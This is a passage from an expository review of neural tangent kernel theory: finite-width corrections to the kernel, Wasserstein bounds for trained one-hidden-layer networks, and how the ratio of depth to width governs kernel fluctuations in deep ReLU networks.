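The bound requires, among other conditions, that $\phi$ is smooth with bounded derivatives, as tanh is, that training follows gradient flow, and that any small group of training inputs is linearly independent. It holds up to a time that grows with the width, though more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

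Huang and Yau also proved that cutting the hierarchy off by holding $O_p$ constant, for even $p$, gives an error of order $n^{-p/2}$ in the outputs on the training set at any fixed time. With $p=2$ the kernel itself is constant, so the prediction gap between a network and its linearization is of order $1/n$ on the training inputs. With $p=4$ the error is of order $1/n^2$, which agrees with Dyer and Gur-Ari's count. Huang and Yau describe how to run the same calculation for new inputs, but their theorem bounds the error only on the training set.

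Such theorems require impractically large widths. The theorem guarantees that the linearized network remains accurate until training has converged only if the width is much larger than $m^{7/2}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is treated as a constant. For the 128 images in Lee and colleagues' experiment, $m^{7/2}$ is about 24 million. The measured $1/n$ behaviour begins at widths thousands of times smaller, so the theorem establishes the exponent but gives little indication of the width at which the scaling begins.

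None of these proofs covers a deep ReLU network trained on many different inputs, the case that Lee and colleagues measured first. Huang and Yau point out that smooth functions can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely, but the bounds on their derivatives, and so the constants in the theorem, grow without limit as the approximation improves. For ReLU, the evidence for the exponent 1 is therefore empirical, consisting of the measured kernel changes and fits such as −1.03 in the table. This evidence is consistent across the experiments.

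### Calculating the prefactor

Counting powers of $n$ does not determine the prefactor. Guillen and colleagues extended the diagrams into a method for calculating it, again for fully connected networks, though they see no conceptual obstacle to other architectures. Each of their diagrams stands for a specific formula as well as a power of $n$. Adding up the diagrams gives recursions that compute each layer's statistics from those of the layer before.

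One of these recursions, which they believe to be new, is for the offset of the average kernel. Write

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat\Theta_0(x,x')\big]=\Theta(x,x')+\frac{b(x,x')}{n}+O(1/n^2),$$

where $\Theta$ is the infinite-width kernel. With one hidden layer $b$ is zero, because the kernel is an average of $n$ independent terms, each with the right mean. From the second hidden layer on, five diagrams contribute. Two of them pass on the previous layer's offsets, in the kernel and in the covariance of the values that enter the units. The other three come from fluctuations in the previous layer: one from the deviation of those values from a Gaussian distribution, and two from their correlation with the fluctuating kernel. Each layer thus adds new corrections to the ones it inherits, so the prefactor depends on depth.

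The recursions contain Gaussian averages over up to four variables, which have no closed formula for most choices of $\phi$. Guillen and colleagues wrote software that reduces most of these averages to integrals over fewer variables and evaluates them numerically. Besides the offset in GeLU networks, they calculated the quantities that determine the kernel's variance and its correlation with the units' values. These also agreed closely with averages over randomly drawn networks.

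For ReLU, the diagonal offset $b(x,x)$ is zero at any depth, and the reason is easiest to see in the forward pass. Given the values in one layer, the weighted sums entering the next layer are Gaussian, with a variance $\hat q$ that fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$ from network to network. The next layer's variance depends on the average of $\phi(z)^2$ for such a Gaussian $z$. For ReLU this average is $\hat q/2$, because $\phi$ keeps half of the distribution and sets the rest to zero. The average is linear in $\hat q$, so the fluctuations average out exactly. For GeLU it is nonlinear in $\hat q$, which produces an offset of order $1/n$, as in the expansion of $g(\hat\Theta)$ earlier. For two different inputs, the ReLU average also depends nonlinearly on the angle between them, so the off-diagonal entries have an offset too.

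The proof covers every activation function $\phi$ that satisfies $\phi(cz)=c\,\phi(z)$ for all $c>0$. These include ReLU and LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The result holds to all orders in $1/n$. Other researchers had already established the ReLU case by different methods. To check the result numerically, Guillen and colleagues sampled five million random four-layer ReLU networks at each of several widths. The average diagonal entry showed no deviation from its infinite-width value, while the off-diagonal entry approached its limit only as the width grew.

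An experiment that measures only the diagonal of the average ReLU kernel would therefore find no finite-width effect, although predictions also depend on the off-diagonal entries. The offset describes untrained networks, so it does not describe how the kernel changes during training. Guillen and colleagues also derived recursions for the averages of the terms that make up $O_3$ and $O_4$, including the correlation of the $O_3$ terms with the output. These averages are needed to calculate the average kernel change from Dyer and Gur-Ari's formula, but the numerical comparisons so far concern networks at initialization.

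## One-hidden-layer networks: a proved bound on the distance after training

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) proves a bound for networks with one hidden layer that applies at any test point and compares the networks with the infinite-width predictor. Huang and Yau's theorem bounds the prediction gap only on the training inputs, and it compares each network with its own linearization. For a test input $x$ and a training time $t$, the 2025 paper bounds how far the distribution of outputs across random initializations is from the predictor's Gaussian distribution.

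Their measure is the Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2$. If each distribution is a heap of sand with a total mass of 1, $W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance the grains can travel to reshape one heap into the other. On a line, keeping the grains in order achieves this minimum, so one can compare 10,000 network outputs with 10,000 Gaussian draws by sorting both lists, pairing the entries by rank and taking the root-mean-square difference. The means of two distributions differ by at most $W_2$, and so do their standard deviations.

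The scatter from the random initial function $f_0$ causes no trouble here, because it is part of both distributions.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The network has $n$ hidden units and $d$ input components, and gradient flow on the squared error trains both layers in the NTK parameterization. If $G_t(x)$ is the infinite-width Gaussian at time $t$, then

$$W_2^2\big(f_t(x),G_t(x)\big)\le r\left(\frac{a_1\log n}{\lambda^3\,n\,d}+\frac{a_2\,d\,(1+t^8)}{\lambda^r\,n^{r/4}}\right).$$

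Here $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix on the training inputs, $r$ is any fixed number from 5 upwards, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ do not depend on $n$, $d$ or $t$. (The theorem as stated has $t^6$, but the detailed proof arrives at $t^8$.)

At a fixed training time the second term is at most of order $n^{-5/4}$, so the first term dominates and the squared distance is of order $\log n/n$. Taking the square root gives $W_2=O(\sqrt{\log n/n})$, which can be compared with the rates of $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$ for kernel changes and prediction gaps. The proved exponent is 1/2, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. Going from width 100 to width 400 reduces the bound by a factor of 1.75, compared with 2 if there were no logarithm. The factor $1/d$ tends to be offset by $a_1$, which contains the squared length of the training inputs and so usually grows in proportion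 to the number of input components $d$.

The theorem assumes that the initial weights are independent standard Gaussians and that $\lambda$ is positive. Mosig García and colleagues cite a result by Carvalho and colleagues that $\lambda$ is positive whenever the training inputs are in general position and $\phi$ is not a polynomial. The theorem also requires $\phi$ and its slope to be bounded and to change at a bounded rate. Sigmoid and tanh satisfy this condition, but ReLU does not. Mosig García and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU too, and mention numerical experiments that suggest it does.

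The last assumption is that the width is large enough for an explicit quantity, which shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, to lie below $\lambda$. For sigmoid units and a single training input $x=1$ with label 1, $\lambda$ is about 0.34, and with $r=5$ the condition holds from about 1,700 units upwards. The bound is still far too large to be informative at that width. With the proof's explicit constant, the bound on the gap between a good network and its linearization falls below 1 only at more than $10^{12}$ units. The paper presents its result as an actionable guide to how width and training time affect the approximation, but like Huang and Yau's theorem, it is a result about the rate.

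### The two halves of the proof

The proof places the linearized network between the trained network and the Gaussian:

$$W_2(f_t,G_t)\le W_2(f_t,f_t^{\rm lin})+W_2(f_t^{\rm lin},G_t).$$

The second distance, between the linearized network and the Gaussian process, is easier to bound. The linearized network's output depends on the initial function and the initial kernel. Basteri and Trevisan (2024) had already proved, in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks*, that the initial function of a fully connected network of any depth is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of a Gaussian process. The initial kernel also differs from its limit by about $1/\sqrt n$. Since the linearized network and the Gaussian process obey linear differential equations of the same form, Grönwall's inequality bounds how much these two initial errors can grow during training. The resulting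 bound on the squared distance is of order $1/n$, with no logarithmic factor.

To bound the first distance, Mosig García and colleagues divide the initializations into good and bad ones. On a good initialization, no weight is larger than $\sqrt{r\log n}$, the sum of the squared weights is not unusually large, and the initial kernel is within $\lambda/2$ of its limit. For good initializations, they adapt an argument from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach's *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019) and Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin's *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021).

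Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the network's gradients can change as the weights move, and let $\hat\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the network's own initial kernel. The argument requires that

$$4L\,\|f_0(X)-y\|<\hat\lambda .$$

As long as the weights stay within a distance $\sqrt{\hat\lambda}/(2L)$ of their starting point, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed fraction of its initial value. The training error then decays exponentially, which limits the total movement of the weights to $2\|f_0(X)-y\|/\sqrt{\hat\lambda}$. By the condition above, this is less than the allowed distance, so the weights never reach that distance and the bound holds throughout training.

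The gap between the network and its linearization is then at most proportional to $L$ at any training or test input. In a network with one hidden layer, $L$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ times the size of the largest output weight. The largest of $n$ Gaussian weights is typically about $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which produces the logarithm in the theorem. Bartlett and colleagues train only the hidden weights and fix the output weights, and both earlier works use a differently scaled loss, so the paper proves a new version for its setting.

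### Rare initializations and long training

The earlier linearization bounds hold with high probability, so they can exclude bad initializations, but a bound on $W_2$ has to include them because $W_2^2$ is an average over all initializations. If the output were off by $\sqrt n$ on a fraction $1/n^2$ of initializations, those alone could add $1/n$ to the squared distance.

On a bad initialization the kernel may have an eigenvalue close to zero, so the training error need not decay and the weights may keep moving throughout training. For these initializations, Mosig García and colleagues use cruder bounds, which hold for every initialization but grow with time, up to $t^8$ for the squared gap. They sort the initializations with oversized weights into shells by size, multiply each shell's bound by the shell's probability, and sum the results. A larger $r$ allows larger weights in the good set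 and makes bad initializations rarer, which gives the factor $n^{-r/4}$.

This is why the time term does not dominate the bound when $t$ grows polynomially in the width. If $t=n^b$, any $r$ above $4+32b$ makes the second term of the theorem smaller than the first for large $n$. For example, $r=21$ is enough for $t=\sqrt n$, but it makes the constant large, since $\lambda^{-r}$ is $10^{21}$ if $\lambda=0.1$. The theorem gives no useful bound for training times that grow exponentially with the width.

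The authors don't know whether the power of $t$ is sharp, but suggest that it might mark the point where training leaves the kernel regime and the network starts to learn features. A simpler explanation is that the bounds are loose. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, so by time $t$ the weights have moved at most $\sqrt{t\,\ell_0}$, where $\ell_0$ is the initial loss. With a bounded $\phi$, the squared output therefore grows at most linearly in $t$, even for bad initializations, and the same holds for the linearized network.

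A time factor also appears in the other half of the proof. The stated bound on the squared distance between the linearized network and the Gaussian is a constant over $n$ at all times, but the detailed proof for test points ends with $(1+t^2)/n$. As written, the argument requires $t$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The factor arises because the proof replaces the training error with its initial value. Keeping the error's exponential decay should remove the factor for all but rare initializations.

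For comparison, *Quantitative convergence of trained quantum neural networks to a Gaussian process* (2024) proves a bound that holds uniformly in time, even as $t\to\infty$, for networks built from quantum circuits. The bound is in the Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$, which averages the distance moved instead of its square and so gives less weight to rare, large errors.

### Experiments with up to 256 units

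Mosig García and colleagues tested the approximation on one-dimensional inputs, with sigmoid units and labels from a noisy sine function. They first trained 100 networks at width 100 and another 100 at width 500 on two training points, for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. They compared the trained functions with the mean and 95% band of the infinite-width predictor only visually, by plotting them together on the interval from −10 to 10.

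The second experiment measured $W_2$ directly. At each of several widths from 2 to 256, they trained 10,000 networks on a single training point for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, which corresponds to $t=10$, and compared the outputs with 10,000 draws from $G_t(x)$. The distance decreased as the width grew. They fitted a power law to it but do not give the exponent in the text. The distance began to decrease at widths much smaller than the 1,700 units the theorem requires in the example above.

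Sampling noise limits how well such an experiment can determine the exponent. The authors estimate that 10,000 samples suffice if 10,000 is much larger than $(n/\log n)^2$, which puts the upper limit at a width of roughly 650. At width 256, 10,000 is about 5 times $(n/\log n)^2$. But this estimate assumes that the squared distance falls as $\log n/n$. Two samples of 10,000 draws from the same Gaussian of variance 1 typically have means about 0.014 apart, so the measured squared distance would level off at around 0.0002 or higher. If the true squared distance were $1/n^2$, it would reach this level at a width of about 70, and a power law fitted to all the widths would show too slow a decline. The experiment therefore supports convergence much more clearly than it supports any particular rate.

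### The faster rate at initialization

A faster rate after training is plausible, because untrained networks have one. Trevisan (2023), in *Wide deep neural networks with Gaussian weights are very close to Gaussian processes*, improved the rate for $W_2$ at initialization from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$, or $n^{-2}$ for the squared distance. For networks with a single output, *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023) deduces from an earlier theorem that $W_1$ lies between $C_0/n$ and $C/n$ for positive constants $C_0$ and $C$. Since $W_1 \le W_2$, the lower bound also applies to $W_2$, so the $1/n$ rate at initialization cannot be improved.

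Two other papers allow non-Gaussian weights. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) bounds $W_1$ at a single input under conditions on fourth moments, but only before training. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also studies networks at initialization, and cites the theorem on trained networks as evidence that the Gaussian approximation still holds after training for networks with one hidden layer.

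Mosig García and colleagues take the $n^{-2}$ rate at initialization as a sign that they can improve their own rate. They suggest finding a sharper estimate of the distance between the network and its linearization, perhaps by defining a good initialization more strictly. That alone would remove only the logarithm, because their bound on the squared distance between the linearized network and the Gaussian is also of order $1/n$.

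This other half is probably loose too. The proof pairs each network with a Gaussian draw and counts the full effect of kernel dispersion, which shifts an individual output by about $1/\sqrt n$. Small random shifts change a distribution much less than they change its individual members. For example, adding independent noise of variance $1/n$ to a Gaussian of variance 1 raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1+1/n}$, so $W_2$ between the old and new distributions is only about $1/(2n)$. At width 100 this is 0.005, although a typical shift is 0.1. The kernel's fluctuations are also uncorrelated with the initial output, because flipping the sign of every output weight flips the sign of $f_0$ and leaves the kernel unchanged. Together with the prediction gap of order $1/n$ that Huang and Yau proved on the training inputs, these observations make an exponent of 1 plausible for $W_2$ after training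 as well, but the argument is heuristic.

### One test point at a time

The constants in the theorem grow with the length of the test point $x$ and with its distance from the training inputs, so the exponent holds at every fixed $x$, but the bound becomes weaker far from the data. Bounding the error over a whole region at once is harder. In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Favaro, Hanin and colleagues bounded the distance between entire random functions at initialization, including their derivatives, on a bounded region. Their bound shrinks as $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times the width. Mosig García and colleagues suggest that extending such inequalities to trained networks could give a bound that holds uniformly in the neighbourhood of a test point.

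## Deep fully connected networks: the ratio of depth to width

In a network with one hidden layer, the width $n$ alone determines how random the initial kernel is. A deep network passes its signal through many random layers, and each adds some randomness. The rates from the earlier sections still hold if the depth $L$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, but their prefactors increase with $L$. If $L$ grows in proportion to $n$, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes.

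### How small random factors multiply

Take a ReLU network with hidden layers of equal width, biases that start at zero and initial weights of variance $2/n$, and let $x^\ell$ be the vector of values in hidden layer $\ell$. Given the previous layer, the $n$ weighted sums that enter layer $\ell$ are independent Gaussians with the same variance. From one layer to the next, the squared length of the signal therefore changes by the factor

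$$N_\ell=\frac{\|x^\ell\|^2}{\|x^{\ell-1}\|^2}=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(u_i)^2,$$

where the $u_i$ are standard Gaussians. Since $\phi(u)^2$ has mean $1/2$ and variance $5/4$, the factor $N_\ell$ has mean 1 and variance $5/n$. The factors of different layers are independent, as Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) show in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, so their second moments multiply. After $L$ layers the mean square of $\|x^L\|^2$, relative to its squared mean, is

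$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L\approx e^{5L/n}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each $\ln N_\ell$ has variance of about $5/n$, and these add up to $5L/n$. At width 1,000 the log-variance is only 0.01 with two hidden layers but 1 with 200, so the size of the fluctuations depends on depth as well as width. Each $\ln N_\ell$ also has a slightly negative mean, about $-5/(2n)$, so the median of the squared length is about $e^{-5L/(2n)}$, or 0.08 if $L=n$. In most such networks the signal shrinks greatly, but the mean squared length is still 1 because a few networks have very large signals.

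The gradients fluctuate in the same way on their way back through the layers. If $\delta^\ell$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weighted sums in layer $\ell$, the diagonal kernel entry is

$$\hat\Theta(x,x)=\sum_\ell\|\delta^\ell\|^2\big(\|x^{\ell-1}\|^2+1\big),$$

where the 1 comes from the biases. Each term contains a product of random factors from almost every layer.

### An exponential law for the kernel

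Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved the corresponding law for the kernel. For a single input $x$ and some constants $c$ and $C$ that do not depend on $L$ or $n$,

$$c\,e^{5L/n}\le\frac{\mathbb E[\hat\Theta_0(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\hat\Theta_0(x,x)]^2}\le C\,e^{5L/n},$$

up to a factor of $1+O(L/n^2)$. (They also count the output layer in the depth, which makes no difference for large $L$.) The initial weights need not be Gaussian, as long as their distribution is symmetric with the right variance and a finite fourth moment. If the layers have different widths, $\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell$ replaces $L/n$, so one narrow layer can contribute as much as many wide ones.

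The 5 in the exponent comes from counting paths. A ReLU network's output is a sum over all input-to-output paths that pass through one active unit per layer, and the squared kernel involves groups of four such paths. Because the weights have random signs, a group contributes to the average only if it uses every connection an even number of times, so the four paths must form two pairs. In any given layer, the two pairs pass through the same unit with probability $1/n$. When they do, the paths can regroup into pairs in three ways, and only one unit has to be active instead of two, which doubles the probability that all four paths are active. Sharing a unit therefore multiplies the contribution by 6, and the average factor per layer is $(1-1/n)+6/n=1+5/n$.

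Hanin and Nica's other theorem concerns the first step of training, with learning rate $\eta$, on a single example of length 1. Relative to the average kernel, the size of the average kernel change is, up to constant factors,

$$\eta\,\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of input components. At fixed depth this falls as $1/n$, in agreement with Dyer and Gur-Ari. The factor $L^2/n_0$ depends on the conventions for inputs and learning rates. For inputs with components of order 1, so that $\|x\|^2$ is about $n_0$, Hanin and Nica's general formula gives $L^2/n$ instead of $L^2/(n\,n_0)$. The kernel itself grows in proportion to $L$, so a step that changes the output by a fixed amount needs a learning rate proportional to $1/L$. With both adjustments, the relative kernel change is of order $(L/n)\,e^{5L/n}$, which depends on depth and width only through their ratio.

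### The dispersion at particular depths and widths

The unknown constants $c$ and $C$ mean that one can't calculate the dispersion of a particular network from this theorem. For small $L/n$ the theorem does not even show that the variance is positive. Seleznova and Kutyniok derived an explicit limit for $L$ and $n$ growing together at a fixed ratio $\lambda=L/n$. For inputs of length 1 with as many components as there are units in a layer, their formula simplifies to

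$$\frac{\mathbb E[\hat\Theta_0(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\hat\Theta_0(x,x)]^2}\to\frac14\left[e^{5\lambda}\Big(\frac1{2\lambda}+\frac{27}{200\lambda^2}\Big)-\frac{3e^{\lambda}}{8\lambda^2}+\frac{6}{25\lambda^2}-\frac{4}{5\lambda}\right]=1+\frac94\lambda+O(\lambda^2).$$

If the ratio of the kernel's second moment to its squared mean is 1, the kernel is deterministic. Subtracting 1 from this ratio and taking the square root gives the standard deviation relative to the mean.

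| Depth L | Width n | L/n | Ratio from the formula | Standard deviation / mean | First-order ratio, 1 + 9L/(4n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.51 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.51 | 1.23 |
| 250 | 500 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Doubling both depth and width leaves the relative standard deviation unchanged, while increasing depth tenfold at the same width more than triples it. Hanin and Nica remark that the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean whenever $L/n$ is bounded away from zero, but at $L/n=0.1$ it is only half the mean.

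For large depth-to-width ratios, the two papers' results conflict. The explicit formula grows as $e^{5\lambda}/(8\lambda)$, which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $e^{5\lambda}$ and so violates Hanin and Nica's lower bound. The likely cause is a step in Seleznova and Kutyniok's proof that treats the forward signal and the backward gradient as correlated only within single layers. This gives a factor of $e^{k/n}$ when both cross the same $k$ layers. But two pairs of paths can also exchange partners in one layer and change back in a later one. Counting these exchanges gives $(e^{5k/n}+2e^{-k/n})/3$ instead, which agrees with the lower bound. The correction starts at order $(L/n)^2$, so it hardly matters for ordinary networks. It changes the formula's value from 1.26 to 1.27 at $L/n=0.1$, from 3.9 to 4.3 at 0.5, and from 23 to about 30 at $L=n$.

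The difference would be hard to detect in simulations. If the squared signal length is roughly log-normal, as the sum of logarithms suggests, half of its second moment at $L=n$ comes from about one network in 250,000. Seleznova and Kutyniok sampled 500 networks per configuration, at widths of 100, 200 and 500, and found good agreement with their formula. A sample of that size will usually miss the rare networks that contribute most to the second moment at large $L/n$.

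### L/n as the expansion parameter

Dyer and Gur-Ari's expansion in powers of $1/n$ treats the depth as a constant, which hides how its coefficients grow. The forward signal shows the problem in its simplest form. Its relative variance is

$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L-1=\frac{5L}{n}+\frac{25L(L-1)}{2n^2}+\dots$$

The coefficient of $1/n$ grows as $L$ and that of $1/n^2$ as $L^2$, where $n is the width and $L$ is the depth. For large $L$, the expansion is therefore a series in $L/n$, and a wide network can still have a large second-order term if it is also deep.

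Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2022) build their textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* around the ratio of depth to width, $L/n$. Like Guillen and colleagues, they use layer-by-layer recursions and keep terms of order $1/n$. If the initial variance lets signals neither grow nor shrink on average, the layers' contributions to three quantities add up in proportion to depth: the deviation of the units' values from a Gaussian distribution, the variance of the kernel, and the correlation between $O_3$ and the output (this correlation drives the average change in the kernel). Relative to the corresponding infinite-width quantities, all three are of order $L/n$.

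Deep fully connected networks fall into three regimes, depending on the ratio of depth $L$ to width $n$. As $L/n$ goes to zero, the network approaches the infinite-width predictor and its kernel stops changing during training. When $L/n$ is small but not zero, the first-order correction describes both the fluctuations across initializations and the change in the kernel, with an error of order $(L/n)^2$. Once $L/n$ is of order 1, all terms of the series in $L/n$ matter, and networks with different initial weights behave very differently.

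How small $L/n$ must be depends on the accuracy needed. For the forward signal, the second-order term is about $2.5\,L/n$ times the first-order term, so it adds 2.5% to the correction at $L/n=0.01$ and 25% at 0.1. For the kernel in the table, the first-order formula gives 1.23 instead of 1.26 at $L/n=0.1$, but only about half the correct value at 0.5. A network with five hidden layers of 500 units is therefore well inside the first-order regime, one with 50 such layers is near its edge, and one with 250 is outside it.

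Hanin and Nica had already suggested that expansions in $1/n$ could be turned into expansions in $L/n$. They also conjectured that small nonzero values of $L/n$ are useful in practice, because the kernel can then adapt to the data while training remains numerically stable. Their theorems cover only a single input and the first training step, leaving open how much the kernel of such a network adapts in total.

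### Ordered, critical and chaotic initialization

All of this assumes a weight variance of exactly $2/n$. More generally, let the variance be $\sigma_w^2/n$ and write $a=\sigma_w^2/2$ for ReLU networks. On average, each layer then multiplies the squared lengths of the signal and the gradient by $a$. After 50 layers, the total factor is about 117 for $a=1.1$ and less than one millionth for $a=0.75$. Initialization is *ordered* if $a<1$, *critical* if $a=1$ and *chaotic* if $a>1$. The names refer to whether two nearby inputs converge or diverge as they pass through the layers. In ReLU networks without initial biases, the angle between two inputs shrinks with depth for any $a$, so for these networks the names describe vanishing and exploding gradients.

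Seleznova and Kutyniok extended the calculation of the dispersion to all three cases by splitting the kernel into a part from the weights and a part from the biases. In the chaotic case the weights dominate, and the ratio tends to

$$\frac{e^{5\lambda}}{2\lambda}\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\lambda}}{4\lambda}\right).$$

At $\lambda=0.1$ this is 1.45, compared with 1.26 for the critical network in the table. Perhaps surprisingly, the limit doesn't depend on how far $a$ lies above 1. (This formula relies on the same questionable step, but the effect at $\lambda=0.1$ is again less than 0.01.)

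In the ordered case the bias part dominates and the ratio tends to 1, even if $L/n$ is large. The gradient shrinks so quickly on its way back that only the last few layers contribute to the kernel, and the number of layers before them is irrelevant. From Seleznova and Kutyniok's finite-size formulas, the relative variance of a very deep ordered network is approximately

$$\frac5n\cdot\frac{a^2}{1-a^2}.$$

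This is an ordinary $1/n$ law with $a^2/(1-a^2)$ in place of the depth. For $\sigma_w^2=1.5$ and $n=500$, the relative variance is 0.013, about as large as in a critical network with three hidden layers. As $a$ approaches 1, this effective depth grows large, and the network gradually comes to behave like a critical one. Seleznova and Kutyniok observed this transition in networks of width 200.

The low dispersion depends on training the biases. If one trains only the weights, a change in $\sigma_w$ multiplies every term of the kernel by the same power of $a$, which cancels from the ratio. The kernel's relative fluctuations would then be as large in an ordered ReLU network as in a chaotic one.

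The results for two different inputs are weaker. Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that the average off-diagonal entry is between a quarter of the diagonal entry and the full diagonal entry, and that its second-moment ratio is at most 16 times the diagonal ratio. In their simulations, the off-diagonal ratio was only slightly higher than the diagonal ratio. Unequal layer widths also affect the predicted dispersion, which is lower for networks whose layers widen from 100 to 500 units than for networks with the same average width whose layers narrow from 500 to 100.

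Earlier experiments support the general picture beyond ReLU networks. In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) estimated the dispersion ratio of ReLU and tanh networks with widths from 50 to 500, using 200 random draws of each. The ratio stayed close to 1 at every depth when $\sigma_w^2$ was small, but grew with depth and fell with width when $\sigma_w^2$ was large. In ReLU networks with $\sigma_w^2=3$, it grew exponentially in $L/n$. The border between these two regimes was roughly where infinite-width theory predicts, and it became sharper as width increased.

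### The kernel during training

The choice of initialization also affects how far the kernel moves. Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that, for a fixed learning rate and a fixed ratio $L/n$, the kernel's average relative change in the first gradient step tends to zero in the ordered case and to infinity in the chaotic case. The change diverges in the chaotic case because gradients explode. Preventing this divergence would require the learning rate to shrink as $a^{-L}$, so training such a network for long at a fixed rate is impractical.

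The 2020 experiments tracked the kernel throughout training. The relative change in the kernel matrix was small in ordered networks and did not increase with depth, while in chaotic networks it was large and did increase with depth. However, gradients vanished in the ordered networks, which quickly became impossible to train as depth increased. A very deep network can therefore be untrainable even if its kernel is nearly deterministic and nearly constant.

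Later experiments weaken the claim for ordered networks. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks of depth 20 and width 300 on MNIST, with $\sigma_w^2$ equal to 1, 2 or 2.2. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and followed the kernel for up to 3,000 epochs (passes through the data). At initialization, the kernel values for two images did not depend on whether they showed the same digit. During training, the kernel matrix developed blocks of larger values for images of the same digit, and they note that the kernel changed substantially even in the ordered case. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers a single step of plain gradient descent on one example.

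In her doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Seleznova (2024) concludes that the kernel of a deep network may stay constant only in the ordered case. Ordered initialization is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a constant kernel at a nonzero depth-to-width ratio. The second half of the thesis starts from the block structure instead of a constant kernel and uses it to analyse the final phase of training.

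### The degenerate deep limit

Taking the width to infinity before increasing the depth avoids the fluctuations, because $L/n$ stays at zero. The kernel is then deterministic, but it becomes less informative as depth grows. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, concluded from this limit that the kernel regime cannot explain the performance of wide, deep networks.

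In ReLU networks without biases, the correlation between any two distinct inputs of length 1 approaches 1 as the signal passes through the layers. At a large depth $k$, the part of the kernel inherited from earlier layers shrinks, relative to the diagonal, by a factor of about $1-3/k$ per layer. A contribution from layer $\ell$ therefore has a relative weight of about $(\ell/L)^3$ at layer $L$. The average of this weight over the layers tends to $\int_0^1 u^3\,du = 1/4$ as $L$ grows. With the diagonal normalized to 1, every off-diagonal entry therefore tends to $1/4$, however similar the two inputs are.

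With $m$ training examples, the mean prediction $\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}y$ then tends to

$$\frac{1}{m+3}\sum_{j=1}^m y_j$$

at every new input $x$. The predictor still fits the training data, but everywhere else it returns roughly the average label. A finite network of the same depth may well do better, so a large prediction gap can reflect a poor infinite-width predictor as much as a poor approximation to it.

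St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, question whether this degeneracy makes the kernel useless for deep networks. They prove that the off-diagonal entries approach $1/4$ with an error of order $1/L$, slowly enough to leave a usable range of depths. The more similar two inputs are, the more layers it takes for their kernel entry to get close to this limit. Larger datasets contain closer pairs, so the depth can grow with the dataset without making the predictions trivial. Very close pairs also give the kernel matrix tiny eigenvalues, which make the fully trained predictor unstable, so St-Arnaud and colleagues stop training early. Their result is consistent with the degenerate limit, which assumes fixed data, unbounded depth and training to convergence.

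They evaluated the infinite-width kernel at depths from 1 to 30, on MNIST images and on random points with 128 components. The off-diagonal entries approached $1/4$ as predicted, and for large datasets the smallest eigenvalue was stable by a depth of about 5. When they chose the depth and stopping time as their theorem prescribes, the size of the trained part of the prediction stayed under control. These experiments support the kernel calculations, but they do not measure test accuracy or compare the kernel with a finite network.

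Another common claim is that nothing inside a very wide network changes during training. To examine it, St-Arnaud and colleagues trained finite ReLU networks on a subset of text8, a dataset of English text, and measured how far the values in the last hidden layer moved.

| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the total change | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change of a single unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |

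They read these numbers as evidence that the layer as a whole keeps moving although its individual units barely do. Kernel theory predicts the same, because $n$ changes of size $1/\sqrt n$ form a vector whose length does not depend on $n$. But tripling the width should then leave the total change the same and reduce the typical change per unit by a factor of about 1.7. Instead, the total more than doubled, and the largest change in a single unit increased by 44%. Two widths are too few to tell whether this is a trend or an effect of the training setup, but the table does not support the idea that the changes in individual units vanish.

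A change in the hidden layer also does not imply a change in the kernel. St-Arnaud and colleagues proved that the inner product of two inputs' hidden values changes during training when the last hidden layer has finite width and the other layers are infinitely wide. In the NTK parameterization, this inner product is of order $n$ and changes by an amount of order 1. The kernel depends on the inner product divided by $n$, which therefore changes by only about $1/n$, the rate that Dyer and Gur-Ari derived. St-Arnaud and colleagues object to calling such networks "lazy", but they do not dispute that the limiting kernel is constant, since their proof uses that fact.

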